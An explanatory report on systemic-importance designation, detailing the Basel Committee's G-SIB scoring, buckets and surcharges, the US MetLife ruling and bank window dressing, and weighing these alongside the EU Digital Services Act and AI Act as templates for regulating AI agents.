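# Systemic-importance designation in banking, platform and AI law as a template for regulating AI agents

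## What is a designation regime, and why consider one for AI agents?

A designation regime is a set of rules under which officials name a few firms, services or products and give them heavier duties than the rest of their industry, because their failure or misuse would harm many others. Bank supervisors built the best-known one after the 2008 financial crisis. The European Union has since added two, through a top tier for very large online platforms and search engines in the Digital Services Act and another for the most capable general-purpose AI models in the AI Act. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. None of these regimes is specific to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools with limited human direction, but all three are possible templates for regulating them.

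Banking is the clearest example. Every bank has to hold capital, a cushion of its owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, must also hold an extra amount, called a surcharge, that does not apply to a regional savings bank. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, put 29 banks on the G-SIB list it released on 25 November 2026. Supervisors sort these banks into buckets, each with its own surcharge. According to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), 16 banks are in the lowest bucket, seven in the second, five in the third, and only JPMorgan Chase in the fourth. A bank's surcharge changes when it moves between buckets. Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that BNP Paribas's surcharge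 would rise to 2% and MUFG's would fall to 1%.

The extra rule addresses the gap between what a bank's owners lose when it collapses and what everyone else loses. The Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that writes the global minimum standards, argues that a bank maximising its own profit can rationally take more risk than is good for the system, because it ignores the damage to others. An expected government rescue makes this worse, because creditors have less reason to monitor the bank and it can take still more risk.

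### Four design choices

Anyone who writes a designation regime has to decide what to measure, how to combine the measurements, how much discretion to give officials, and what duties designation should impose.

Nobody can observe systemic importance directly, so lawmakers choose indicators, which are measurable proxies for it. The Basel Committee uses thirteen, from a bank's total exposures to the payments it processes. The Digital Services Act uses one, the number of people in the EU who use a service in an average month, and sets the threshold at 45 million. The AI Act starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and adds other criteria in Annex XIII. Choosing an indicator also means choosing what unit to measure. JPMorgan Chase is on the bank list as one consolidated group, whereas Google has five separate entries, including Search and Maps,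 on the European Commission's list of designated services.

A regime that designates by user count alone has only one indicator, but a regime with several needs a way to combine them. Basel supervisors weight their indicators and add them into a composite score. Under Annex XIII, the Commission weighs a list of indicators case by case.

Regimes differ in whether officials can depart from the result. Bank supervisors call this power supervisory judgment, and the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* notes that a bank may end up in a different bucket from the one its score alone would give, though the Committee expects such cases to be rare. The AI Act gives officials more discretion. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

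Duties can rise gradually or all at once. A bank's surcharge grows with its systemic-importance score. The Digital Services Act has a single top tier, so Roblox, with 46.6 million monthly users in the EU, has the same extra obligations as YouTube, with 416.6 million.

These choices are largely independent, so a legislator writing rules for AI agents could borrow the bank regime's graded duties without its thirteen indicators, or the user count without the single tier.

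### Importance is different from the chance of failure

Systemic importance means the harm that others would suffer if a firm or product failed or someone misused it, regardless of how likely that is. The Basel Committee borrows terms from credit risk to make this point. The score should reflect the loss given default to the whole world economy, not the probability of default.

Suppose a very large bank has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, and its failure would cost the rest of the economy €400 billion. A small, reckless lender has a one-in-twenty chance of failing, at a cost to others of €1 billion. The small lender is fifty times as likely to fail, and a depositor might sensibly avoid it. Only the large bank is systemically important. (These figures are invented, but the ordering holds for any numbers of roughly this shape.)

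Impact determines which banks face the surcharge, and the surcharge then lowers the probability of failure at the banks where failure would do the most damage. This can seem harsh, because a very large bank cannot get off the list by showing that it is well managed.

Misuse belongs in the definition because platforms and AI systems can hurt people without breaking down. A bank endangers others mostly by failing, but a social network can spread dangerous falsehoods while working as its engineers intended. The recitals of the Digital Services Act, in the text from the Council of the EU, therefore name the design, functioning and use of a service as sources of risk, along with misuse by its users. An AI agent could cause harm by misreading its instructions or by correctly following a fraudster's.

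Once the Commission has designated a platform, however, the provider must weigh both the severity and the probability of each danger when it assesses its own service. A regime can therefore use importance to choose which firms to bind and risk, in the ordinary sense of likelihood and severity together, to shape what those firms must do.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

All three regimes claim to address systemic risk, and lawmakers have meant something different by it each time.

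In banking, systemic risk means contagion. Banks owe each other money, so when one fails, another loses money and may then fail to pay a third. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea through several decades of financial scholarship. The definitions it collects all describe a breakdown of the system itself rather than one of its parts, typically through a chain of successive losses.

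The Digital Services Act does not define "systemic risk". Instead, it lists four categories of harm to society that the largest services must assess: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights such as free expression and privacy; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being. These harms are systemic because a single service reaches so many people, and they can occur without any firm collapsing or trouble spreading from one company to another.

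The AI Act defines systemic risk in point 65 of *Article 3* as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Point 64 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and on each other's products.

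Which risks count depends heavily on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think can be read in three ways. If it refers to kinds of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, it could exclude many risks, because older models pose the same kinds. If it refers to the level of risk, a danger counts when the most advanced models make it markedly greater, for example by giving a would-be weapons maker far more useful help than earlier models could. On the loosest reading, a capability need only be present in the leading models, so plain text generation would qualify, along with risks it creates, such as large-scale discrimination or the mass production of false statements. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading, but they conclude that the law as written requires a marked increase in risk, because the Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute.

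That seems the better reading of the text, but it has the awkward result that a danger equally severe in old and new models is not a systemic risk under the Act, however severe it is. Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem", in which an older model can drop out of the class as stronger ones appear, even though people use it in the same way and it is as dangerous as before. They judge that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better, partly because it does not tie that risk to the frontier.

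For agents, the choice of meaning has practical consequences. A mediocre model might place orders and move money for thousands of companies. The AI Act's definition fits this model badly because its capabilities are nowhere near the frontier. A meaning concerned with public debate also fits badly, since few people may ever look at the model's output. The old banking meaning fits rather well, because one agent's bad order becomes another firm's problem. Hacker and colleagues allow for this in their own scheme, which includes correlated failures across many models and mentions parallel or coordinated failures among autonomous agents as an example.

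### What makes an AI system an agent

When a small wholesaler's supplier goes bankrupt, the owner might ask a chatbot for help and get a list of alternative suppliers and a draft email. The owner then calls two of the companies, picks one, sends the order and pays. The same underlying model could instead run as an agent, with access to the firm's email, stock records and bank account, and the goal of keeping the warehouse full for under €20,000 a month. The agent finds suppliers, has a second AI system check their credit, places an order, pays the deposit and switches supplier when the price changes. The owner may learn of all this only at the end of the month.

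Both cases involve the same model with the same training compute, but they differ in how far a mistake can spread before a person sees it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic AI as a language model with three added features, all of which the wholesaler's agent has. The system works out how to reach a goal set by the user and revises its approach as it learns more. It can call on tools and recruit other AI systems as assistants. It also acts directly on the outside world, for example by making payments. Reed and colleagues call the agent's freedom to choose how to reach the goal solution autonomy, and distinguish it from goal autonomy, which stays with the human user. Solution autonomy makes an agent useful, but it is also why the agent's actions can surprise the user.

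Agency is the degree to which a system acts by itself: how autonomous it is, how wide a range of actions it can take, and how complex its goals are. If the wholesaler requires a human signature on every payment over €1,000, the agent's agency falls, even though the model is unchanged. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI system's proposals can drift into rubber-stamping them, so agency may fall by less than the owner thinks. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", but "agent" is not among the 68 terms defined in Article 3.

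### Why designate agents, and the main difficulty

The argument for designation starts from the cost of compliance. The heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act include formal risk assessments, independent audits with access to data and premises, and data access for outside researchers. A large company can afford these, but a three-person firm that sells a scheduling agent to dentists probably can't, and the public would gain little if it tried. Hacker and colleagues, writing about AI models in general, give three practical reasons to confine heavy duties to a few: sparing small and medium-sized firms, setting a clear threshold for everyone, and directing enforcement staff to the most likely sources of trouble. They also caution that such thresholds are policy choices, which lawmakers should not present as proof that everything below them is safe, and this applies equally to agents.

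Cost alone would justify light duties for everyone, but designation makes sense only if the danger is also concentrated enough for a short list to cover most of it. There is some reason to expect this, because hundreds of products can depend on one underlying model, and a flaw in that model then appears in all of them at once. But Hacker and colleagues point out that a small system deep inside critical infrastructure can also cause systemic harm, and a list of the biggest names would miss it. The case for designation therefore depends on how concentrated the danger from agents is, which remains an open empirical question.

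Part of the AI industry already falls under such a regime. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, with a reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in the top tier and gives OpenAI's deadline to comply as January 2027. The designation was based on the number of users, which doesn't reflect whether they ask ChatGPT for recipes or give it control of their bank accounts.

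The main worry about extending designation to agents is that they change quickly and that agency is hard to measure. Bank supervisors can work with old data because a bank's role in the world economy seldom changes much within a year; the Basel Committee scores available in November 2025 used figures from the end of 2024. An agent can gain access to a payment system in an afternoon. Its conduct can also shift without any update as its interactions accumulate, which Reed and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift". The Digital Services Act partly addresses planned changes. Article 34 requires a designated service to reassess its risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022), but drift involves no launch that would trigger a reassessment.

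Measurement is the harder part of the problem. Banks report their payments in currency, which supervisors can add up, but agency has no such unit. An agent that recruits other agents also has no fixed boundary within which to measure it. It is unclear, too, who would report. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how customers will use the models, while businesses that use an agent know the job it does but may know nothing about its failure modes.

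## How does the Basel Committee score a bank's systemic importance?

A bank's Basel score is roughly its average share of the combined business of the world's largest banks. A bank with 3% of their exposures, 3% of their payments and 3% of everything else the Basel Committee measures scores 300 basis points (bp), where one basis point is 0.01%. Supervisors compare the score with a fixed cut-off, and the bank's capital surcharge depends on how far the score exceeds it. The rules are in one chapter of the Basel Committee's *Scope and definitions*, in a version that took effect in November 2021. The Committee's *Structure of the consolidated Basel Framework* (2024) lists a successor that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

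### Which banks report

The Committee calculates each bank's share of a sample total because it can't gather figures from every bank in the world. The sample includes the 75 largest banks by total exposures, a measure that counts loans, securities, derivatives and commitments to lend, with little adjustment for risk. It also includes any bank that was a G-SIB the year before, unless supervisors agree on a compelling reason to drop it, and any bank that a national supervisor puts forward. Each bank reports as a single group, so a subsidiary in Singapore counts towards its parent in London, and loans between the two cancel out.

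National supervisors collect the figures and pass them to the Committee's secretariat. If a bank doesn't supply a number, its supervisor has to estimate it from public information, according to the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026). Every bank with exposures above €200 billion must also publish its own indicators. That includes some banks outside the sample, such as American Express and Nationwide in the 2025 exercise, whose figures do not enter the totals. Since the Committee publishes the totals, anyone can recalculate a bank's score. The Committee wanted this so that banks could work out in advance how a business decision would affect their surcharge.

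### Five categories and thirteen indicators

The score has five categories, each worth 20%. Three of them (size, interconnectedness and substitutability) come from a 2009 report to the G20 finance ministers by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board. The Basel Committee added cross-border activity because it wanted to identify globally important banks, and complexity because a complicated bank is harder to wind up.

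| Category | Indicator | Weight in the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial institutions | 6.67% |
| | Debts to other financial institutions | 6.67% |
| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% |
| | Payments | 6.67% |
| | Underwriting of new shares and bonds | 3.33% |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% |
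| Complexity | Face value of over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% |
| | Securities held for trading or available for sale | 6.67% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims outside the home country | 10% |
| | Liabilities outside the home country | 10% |

Size has only one indicator. The Committee reasons that rivals can't quickly take over the work of a very large bank, and that its failure is more likely to damage confidence in the whole financial system.

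Interconnectedness covers the contracts through which one institution's distress reaches another. Its three indicators are what a bank has lent to other financial firms, what it owes them, and its securities outstanding. For the third, the Committee would have liked to know how many of a bank's bonds and other securities belong to financial firms, but these change hands in the market and the bank can't report who owns them. So in 2011 the Committee decided to count all the marketable securities a bank has issued, whoever holds them.

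A high "substitutability" score means that a bank is hard to replace. The Committee lengthened the category's name to "substitutability/financial institution infrastructure" after readers found the original confusing. The category covers services that other firms depend on: keeping clients' securities safe (custody), moving money, bringing new shares and bonds to market (underwriting), and trading existing ones. Underwriting and trading volume each get half the usual weight because both reflect the supply of liquidity to securities markets, the first for new securities and the second for existing ones.

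Complexity is a proxy for the time and money needed to wind the bank up. Over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Level 3 assets have no observable market price, so the bank values them with its own models. The securities indicator counts holdings that the bank might have to sell at a discount in a panic. It excludes the most liquid ones because a bank can sell those without pushing down the price. Cross-border activity also partly reflects how hard the bank would be to wind up, since more authorities have to coordinate when a bank that operates in more countries fails.

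This list dates from a revision in July 2018. The Basel Committee added trading volume as the thirteenth indicator, changed the weights within the substitutability category, began counting insurance subsidiaries towards six of the indicators, and redefined the cross-border indicators to match international banking statistics. Supervisors first used the revised method in 2022, with data from the end of 2021.

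Nobody has shown that the five categories deserve equal weight. The Committee calls its indicators approximate proxies, and it chose them over statistical models of each bank's contribution to systemic risk because it thought those models were too immature to rely on. Size probably counts for more than its official 20%, because a bigger bank tends to score higher on the other indicators as well. Many commenters on the 2011 proposal complained about this correlation.

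### From amounts to a score

For each indicator, supervisors convert the bank's amount into euros, divide it by the total for the sample and multiply by 10,000:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000

The sample banks' exposures totalled €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank with exposures of about €3,368 billion has 3% of that total and scores 300 basis points for size. For trading volume, the Committee's *Finalisation of various technical amendments* (2023) has supervisors average the bank's share of trading in bonds and its share of trading in equities and other securities.

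Supervisors then average the indicator scores within each category, using the half weights for underwriting and trading volume, and average the five categories:

total score = (size + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity + cross-border activity) ÷ 5

They round the result to the nearest whole basis point.

Each indicator is measured against its own sample total, so a euro adds far more to a bank's score when that total is small. The sample held only €756 billion of Level 3 assets at the end of 2024. Another €10 billion of them would add nearly 9 bp to a bank's total score through that indicator, while €10 billion of ordinary lending would add less than 0.2 bp through the size indicator. (Both figures ignore the slight rise in the sample total.) This may help explain why changes in complexity have caused most of the recent moves between buckets.

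### The cap on substitutability

When the Committee tested the method on data from 2009 to 2011, substitutability influenced scores more than the Committee had intended. Banks that dominate custody, payments or underwriting received very high scores, because a few firms handle most of this business and so have large shares of it. In 2013 the Committee capped the substitutability score at 500 bp, so the category can now add at most 100 bp to a bank's total score. The cap lowers the highest possible total from 10,000 bp to 8,100 bp.

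The cap is hard to defend on principle. If two or three banks carry out most of the world's custody or payments, customers would struggle to replace them, and the cap discards that information. It also removes the incentive to shrink, since a bank far above 500 bp can give up much of its payments business without lowering its score. The argument for the cap is that the Committee never meant one category to outweigh the other four.

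The Committee has also been uneasy about the cap. In 2018 it planned to look for another way to measure substitutability at its next three-yearly review, so that it could remove the cap. The Basel Committee's *G-SIB assessment methodology review process* (2021) then replaced the three-yearly reviews with continuous monitoring, and the cap remains. Risk Quantum, Risk.net's data desk, calculated in *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges* that JPMorgan and Citigroup would both have faced higher capital requirements without it.

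### Cut-off, buckets and surcharges

A bank that scores 130 bp or more is a G-SIB, unless supervisors use their limited power to depart from the score. The sample's scores add up to 10,000 bp before caps, so the average in a sample of exactly 75 banks would be 133 bp. The cutoff is therefore about the average score among the world's largest banks.

Above the cut-off, each bucket is 100 bp wide. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* sets the surcharge for each:

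| Bucket | Score | Surcharge (share of risk-weighted assets) | Banks on the November 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 bp | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 bp | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 330–429 bp | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 bp | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 bp | 1.0% | 16 |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets with the safer ones counted at less than full value. Banks must meet the surcharge entirely with common equity, meaning shareholders' money and retained profits, which takes losses before any other kind of capital. The Basel Committee requires every bank to hold common equity of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets plus a general buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 7%. With its surcharge, a bank in bucket 4 needs 9.5%, before any national additions. A bank that falls short must agree a plan with its supervisor to rebuild its capital, and its dividends are restricted until it has carried out the plan.

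The Committee deliberately left bucket 5 empty. Moving up a bucket normally adds half a percentage point to a bank's capital requirement, but moving into bucket 5 adds a full point, which gives the bank at the top of the list a strong reason to stop growing. If a bank entered bucket 5 anyway, the Committee would open a bucket 6 at 4.5%, and it would keep adding buckets in one-point steps so that there was always one with a higher requirement above the largest bank.

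The surcharge rises in steps, so it changes only when a bank's score moves into a different bucket. A bank whose score rises from 331 to 428 basis points keeps the same surcharge, while a rise from 329 to 330 adds half a percentage point. A bank close to a threshold therefore has an obvious reason to watch its year-end figures.

### A worked example

A hypothetical bank that is fairly large and unusually strong in custody and payments might have category scores of 300 basis points for size, 250 for interconnectedness, 1,200 for substitutability, 350 for complexity and 300 for cross-border activity.

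The 1,200 might come from an 18% share of custody, 12% of payments, 6% of underwriting and 6% of trading volume. Custody and payments each have a weight of one third in the category, and underwriting and trading volume each have a weight of one sixth, so the sum is 600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 1,200.

Without the cap, the total score would be:

(300 + 250 + 1,200 + 350 + 300) ÷ 5 = 480 bp

That would put the bank in bucket 4, with a surcharge of 2.5%. With the cap, supervisors replace the 1,200 with 500:

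(300 + 250 + 500 + 350 + 300) ÷ 5 = 340 bp

The bank is in bucket 3 and has a 2.0% capital surcharge. If it has €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would have to hold another €5 billion of equity without the cap. If it sells half of its custody and payments business, customers become less dependent on it and its uncapped substitutability score falls to 700 bp, but its total score stays at 340 because 700 bp is still above the cap. If it instead lowers its complexity score from 350 to 295 bp, its total falls to 329 and it moves down to bucket 2.

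### Why the indicators have to be amounts

The formula works only with quantities that supervisors can add up across banks, and the wholesale funding ratio in the original 2011 method did not fit. This ratio is the share of a bank's funding that comes from professional investors and other institutions rather than ordinary depositors. The Committee included it to indicate how closely a bank was tied to the rest of the financial system.

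Suppose a giant bank gets 40% of its funding this way and a small one gets 80%. The two ratios add up to 120%, which isn't a total amount of funding. Dividing each bank's ratio by that sum gives the small bank twice the giant's score, even though the giant's failure would leave far more institutions unpaid. The Committee acknowledged in 2011 that the ratio compared each bank with an average, while every other indicator compared it with a total amount, and that this could cause confusion. Partly for this reason, it replaced the ratio with securities outstanding.

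Some Committee members had wanted to keep the ratio because it showed how exposed a bank was to a sudden loss of funding. Another concern was that its replacement, another balance-sheet amount, would mostly track size.

The same restriction applies when the method is used in another industry. A regulator who wanted to score the autonomy of AI agents this way would first need to express it as an amount, such as the value of the payments the agents make without a person's approval.

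### What scoring by shares leaves out

If every bank in the sample doubled in size, the sample total would also double, and no bank's score would change. The sample's total exposures rose by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, from €66,313 billion to €112,282 billion, although part of the increase comes from changes in the sample and the addition of insurance subsidiaries. A bank that kept a 3% share throughout would have grown its exposures from about €2.0 trillion to €3.4 trillion, but its size score would have stayed at 300 bp.

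A bank's score can also rise even if the bank has not changed. Level 3 assets in the sample fell from €595 billion at the end of 2013 to €387 billion at the end of 2017. If a bank had held €20 billion throughout, its score on that indicator would have risen from 336 to 517 bp, adding about 12 bp to its total score.

The Committee chose shares because they put very different quantities on one scale. In 2024, the sample's payments came to about €3.4 quadrillion, more than 4,000 times its Level 3 assets. Shares are also meant to reflect a bank's lasting place in the system rather than the economic cycle. Banks objected in 2011 that a bank could shrink without lowering its score if its competitors shrank as well. The Committee accepted the point and agreed to freeze the sample totals for three years at a time, which would have made the scores absolute between resets.

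In 2013 the Committee abandoned its plan to freeze the totals, because it found no practical way to strip out exchange-rate movements and expected scores to jump whenever it reset the totals. It now updates them every year, so when one bank corrects its figures, every other bank's score shifts slightly. The cut-off and bucket boundaries have not changed since the Committee set them using data from the end of 2012.

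Scores based on shares measure how much each bank matters relative to the others, but not whether banking as a whole has become more dangerous. That gap may be tolerable in a mature industry with many other rules on capital, but it would be more serious in a young one. If every provider of AI agents grew at the same rate, the use of agents could grow tenfold in a year without changing any provider's score.

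### The reasoning behind the surcharge

The surcharge is based on the principle that a bank should be less likely to fail if its failure would cost others more. In 2011 the Committee considered how large the surcharge would have to be to reduce a G-SIB's expected impact (the probability that it fails multiplied by the cost to others) to that of the largest banks that are not G-SIBs.

As an invented example, suppose a large ordinary bank has a 0.4% chance of failing in a given year and its failure would cost others €100 billion. The expected cost is €400 million a year. If a G-SIB's failure would cost others €400 billion, its annual chance of failing has to be 0.1% to give the same expected cost. Extra capital lowers that chance because the bank can absorb larger losses before its owners' stake is wiped out.

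To set the surcharge, the Committee had to estimate how much more damage a G-SIB's failure would do than another bank's, and how much safer each additional point of capital makes a bank. Nobody can estimate either precisely. The Committee's analysis produced surcharges from 1% to 8% of risk-weighted assets, with central estimates of around 2% to 4%. Citing the uncertainty in measuring systemic risk, it chose 1% to 2.5%, plus the empty bucket at 3.5%, all in the lower half of that range. Even the bottom of the range is above zero, so commenters who complained that the surcharge lacked an empirical basis went too far. But the Committee could not have used the analysis to choose 2.5% over 4%, so the exact figures were a policy choice.

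The Committee also relied on economic estimates from a group of officials called the Macroeconomic Assessment Group. The group calculated that raising capital at G-SIBs by one percentage point would slow economic growth by 0.7 basis points a year if banks had eight years to adjust, and by 1.1 basis points a year if they had four. It estimated that the G-SIB framework would produce a benefit of 40 to 50 basis points of GDP a year by making financial crises rarer. The benefit looks much larger than the cost, but its size depends on assumptions about how likely and how expensive crises are.

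The Basel surcharges are minimums, and *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (2026) notes that national authorities may exceed them. The US Federal Reserve does so, using its own scoring method. Migliorato (2025), in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring*, reported that this method gives JPMorgan twice the Basel surcharge.

### The 2026 list

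The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the year before, and only BNP Paribas and MUFG changed buckets. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report, names the banks in the buckets below JPMorgan's. Bucket 3 contains Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). Bucket 2 contains Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, China Construction Bank, Barclays, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs and UBS. The 16 banks in bucket 1 include Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and MUFG, which moved there this year.

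Four of the Chinese banks are the world's largest lenders by assets (S&P Global, 2025), so a ranking by size alone would put them at the top. In the Basel ranking, ICBC is one bucket below JPMorgan and the other three are two buckets below, in the same bucket as Goldman Sachs, a much smaller bank with a large trading business. The other four categories, whatever their weaknesses, therefore change the result.

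ICBC reached bucket 3 only in 2025, when Bank of America also moved up and Deutsche Bank moved down. The FSB (2025) attributed those moves largely to changes in the complexity of the banks' activities, and in 2026 it again named complexity as the main influence on scores.

### From year-end data to a binding surcharge

The 2026 list uses figures from the end of 2025. The Committee issued its reporting instructions on 20 January 2026. Banks generally had four months from the end of their financial year to publish their indicators, and until 31 July to submit corrections. Supervisors review the data from June to August, and the Committee computes the final scores in August.

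The Committee approves the results in early autumn and sends them to the Financial Stability Board, which publishes the list in November. In 2025 it approved them on 2 October (Basel Committee, 2025). The surcharges from the November 2025 list take effect on 1 January 2027. If the same interval applies to the 2026 list, BNP Paribas must meet its higher surcharge from 1 January 2028, two years after the date of the figures that raised it.

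Under the Committee's standard, a bank whose score rises into a higher bucket has 12 months to meet the higher capital requirement. If its score later falls into a lower bucket, it can hold less capital immediately, unless its national authority delays the change.

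## When may supervisors depart from the score, and how have banks responded to it?

Supervisors can override the Basel score, but the Basel Committee has made overrides hard to obtain, so a bank that wants a lower surcharge is better off changing the figures used to calculate its score. Many banks have done so. Some of these changes have lasted, as the Committee intended, but others ended soon after the reporting date.

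### The Basel rules on judgment

Supervisors can add a bank that scores below the 130 bp cut-off to the G-SIB list, or move a listed bank to a different bucket. The Basel Committee's 2013 standard reserved such overrides for "exceptional, egregious cases".

An override, like the score, must reflect the damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Supervisors also can't consider the quality of the home country's laws for winding up failed banks, although a national authority that distrusts its own wind-up arrangements can still impose a higher surcharge. The Basel Committee requires well-documented evidence that others can verify. Some of it comes from ancillary indicators, which are figures banks report in addition to the thirteen used in the score, such as the number of countries they operate in. Supervisors can also use information that doesn't fit into an indicator,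 and the Committee gives the example of a major restructuring. If a bank sold its derivatives business in February, its figures from the previous December would still include the whole business.

The Committee first calculates every score and bucket mechanically. A bank's home supervisor, or a supervisor in another country where the bank operates, can then propose a change, but only if it would materially affect the bank, such as by changing its surcharge. The Committee makes a recommendation, and the Financial Stability Board and national authorities make the final decision in consultation with the Committee.

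The standard of proof depends on which authority wants the change. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's surcharge than to raise it. The reverse applies to any other authority, so an American supervisor would face the tougher test if it wanted a French bank in a higher bucket. The Committee justifies this by saying that it only sets minimum standards. The rule also makes it harder for supervisors to favour a national champion or burden a foreign rival.

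Overrides seem to be rare, though there is no official count. In 2011, home supervisors added two of the 29 banks on the first list. In 2012, the Basel Committee named 28 banks using a provisional cut-off and judgment, without separating the two. The Committee's online dashboard has scores since 2014, so anyone can find overrides since then by looking for banks whose bucket does not match their score. The five bucket changes in 2025 and 2026 appear to result more from the indicators than from judgment, since the FSB attributed them mainly to complexity.

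### The US Council and the MetLife ruling

The United States chose nearly the opposite design for financial companies that are not banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress, or its activities, could threaten US financial stability. The Act lists ten considerations, including leverage, links to other large firms and existing regulation, and lets the Council consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. It sets no weights or cut-off score. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary's.

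The Council's 2012 guidance used numerical thresholds only to choose which companies to examine. A company had to have at least $50 billion of assets and cross one of five other thresholds. The Council then explained each decision in a long written argument about that company. In 2013 and 2014 it designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife, the largest life insurer in the country.

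MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, mainly because the Council had not followed its own guidance. The guidance sorted the evidence into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability were for judging how much damage a company's distress would do, and leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation were for judging how vulnerable the company was to distress. In MetLife's case the Council assumed distress and used all six categories to judge the damage. An agency may change its approach if it acknowledges and explains the change, but the Council had denied making one.

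Judge Collyer also found the analysis of damage inadequate. The guidance defined a threat to financial stability as a disruption severe enough to significantly harm the wider economy. The Council had identified firms with money at stake in MetLife, but it had not estimated what they would lose after collateral and other protections, or shown how those losses would cause harm on that scale. Finally, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She held that cost was relevant under the Act, partly because expensive rules could themselves weaken the company.

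The Basel rules forbid supervisors to consider how likely a bank is to fail, while the Council lost in court partly because it had ignored how likely the company was to fail. The two positions are compatible, because the court was enforcing the method that the Council had published. A regulator that relies on judgment is bound by the criteria it writes down, and each designation gives the company's lawyers new reasoning to challenge. The same would apply to anyone who designated AI agents case by case, and it is a risk for the European Commission where it uses its discretion over AI models. With a score, most of the argument happens once, when officials choose the formula.

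The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on the reasoning. By then the Council had released AIG and GE Capital, which had sold most of its lending business. It released Prudential later that year, which left no designated non-bank companies.

In December 2019 the Council revised its guidance to reflect the ruling. It committed to address risky activities across a whole industry first, and to designate a single company only if that failed. It also committed to assess how likely the company was to get into distress, and to designate it only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. In November 2023, under a different administration, the Council dropped all three commitments and published a separate framework describing vulnerabilities and the channels through which trouble spreads. This removed the conflict between guidance and practice that had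 led the court to overturn MetLife's designation. It did not resolve the point about cost, because Judge Collyer had based that on the Act itself.

### Window dressing at the end of the year

Most of the Basel indicators measure a bank's balance sheet on the last day of its financial year. A bank can therefore cut its business in December, report a lower score, and rebuild in January, a practice supervisors call window dressing.

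A bank can lower its capital requirement by reducing its score by a few basis points if that moves it into a lower bucket. Suppose a bank scores 335 bp and holds 10% of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives, which contribute about 67 bp of that score. If it cuts them by a fifth and no other bank does, its share falls to about 8.2% and its total score falls by about 12 bp, to 323. This moves it from bucket 3 to bucket 2 and lowers its capital requirement by half a percentage point.

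Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018), in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, looked for this pattern at 97 euro area banks, eight of them G-SIBs, from the third quarter of 2014 to the end of 2017. They used confidential supervisory data to estimate each bank's score every quarter instead of once a year. Scores fell by 2.3 bp on average in the fourth quarter. The fall was 3.2 bp larger at banks that had to report their indicators but were not G-SIBs, and 11.6 bp larger at G-SIBs, or about 14 bp in total. Reporting banks that had been within 20 or 30 bp of a bucket boundary the year before cut their scores more than other reporting banks.

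Much of the decline came from repos, which are very short-term loans secured by securities. They are easy to wind down because many mature within days, and they count towards size, interconnectedness and often cross-border activity. Banks with large repo businesses cut their scores by about 7.3 basis points more than other banks.

The estimates have some weaknesses. Behn and colleagues had no quarterly data for substitutability or for one of the complexity indicators. They also had to divide each bank's figures for the first three quarters by the sample totals from the previous year-end, which could overstate scores during the year and so exaggerate the year-end fall. A later version, *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022), again found larger cuts at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

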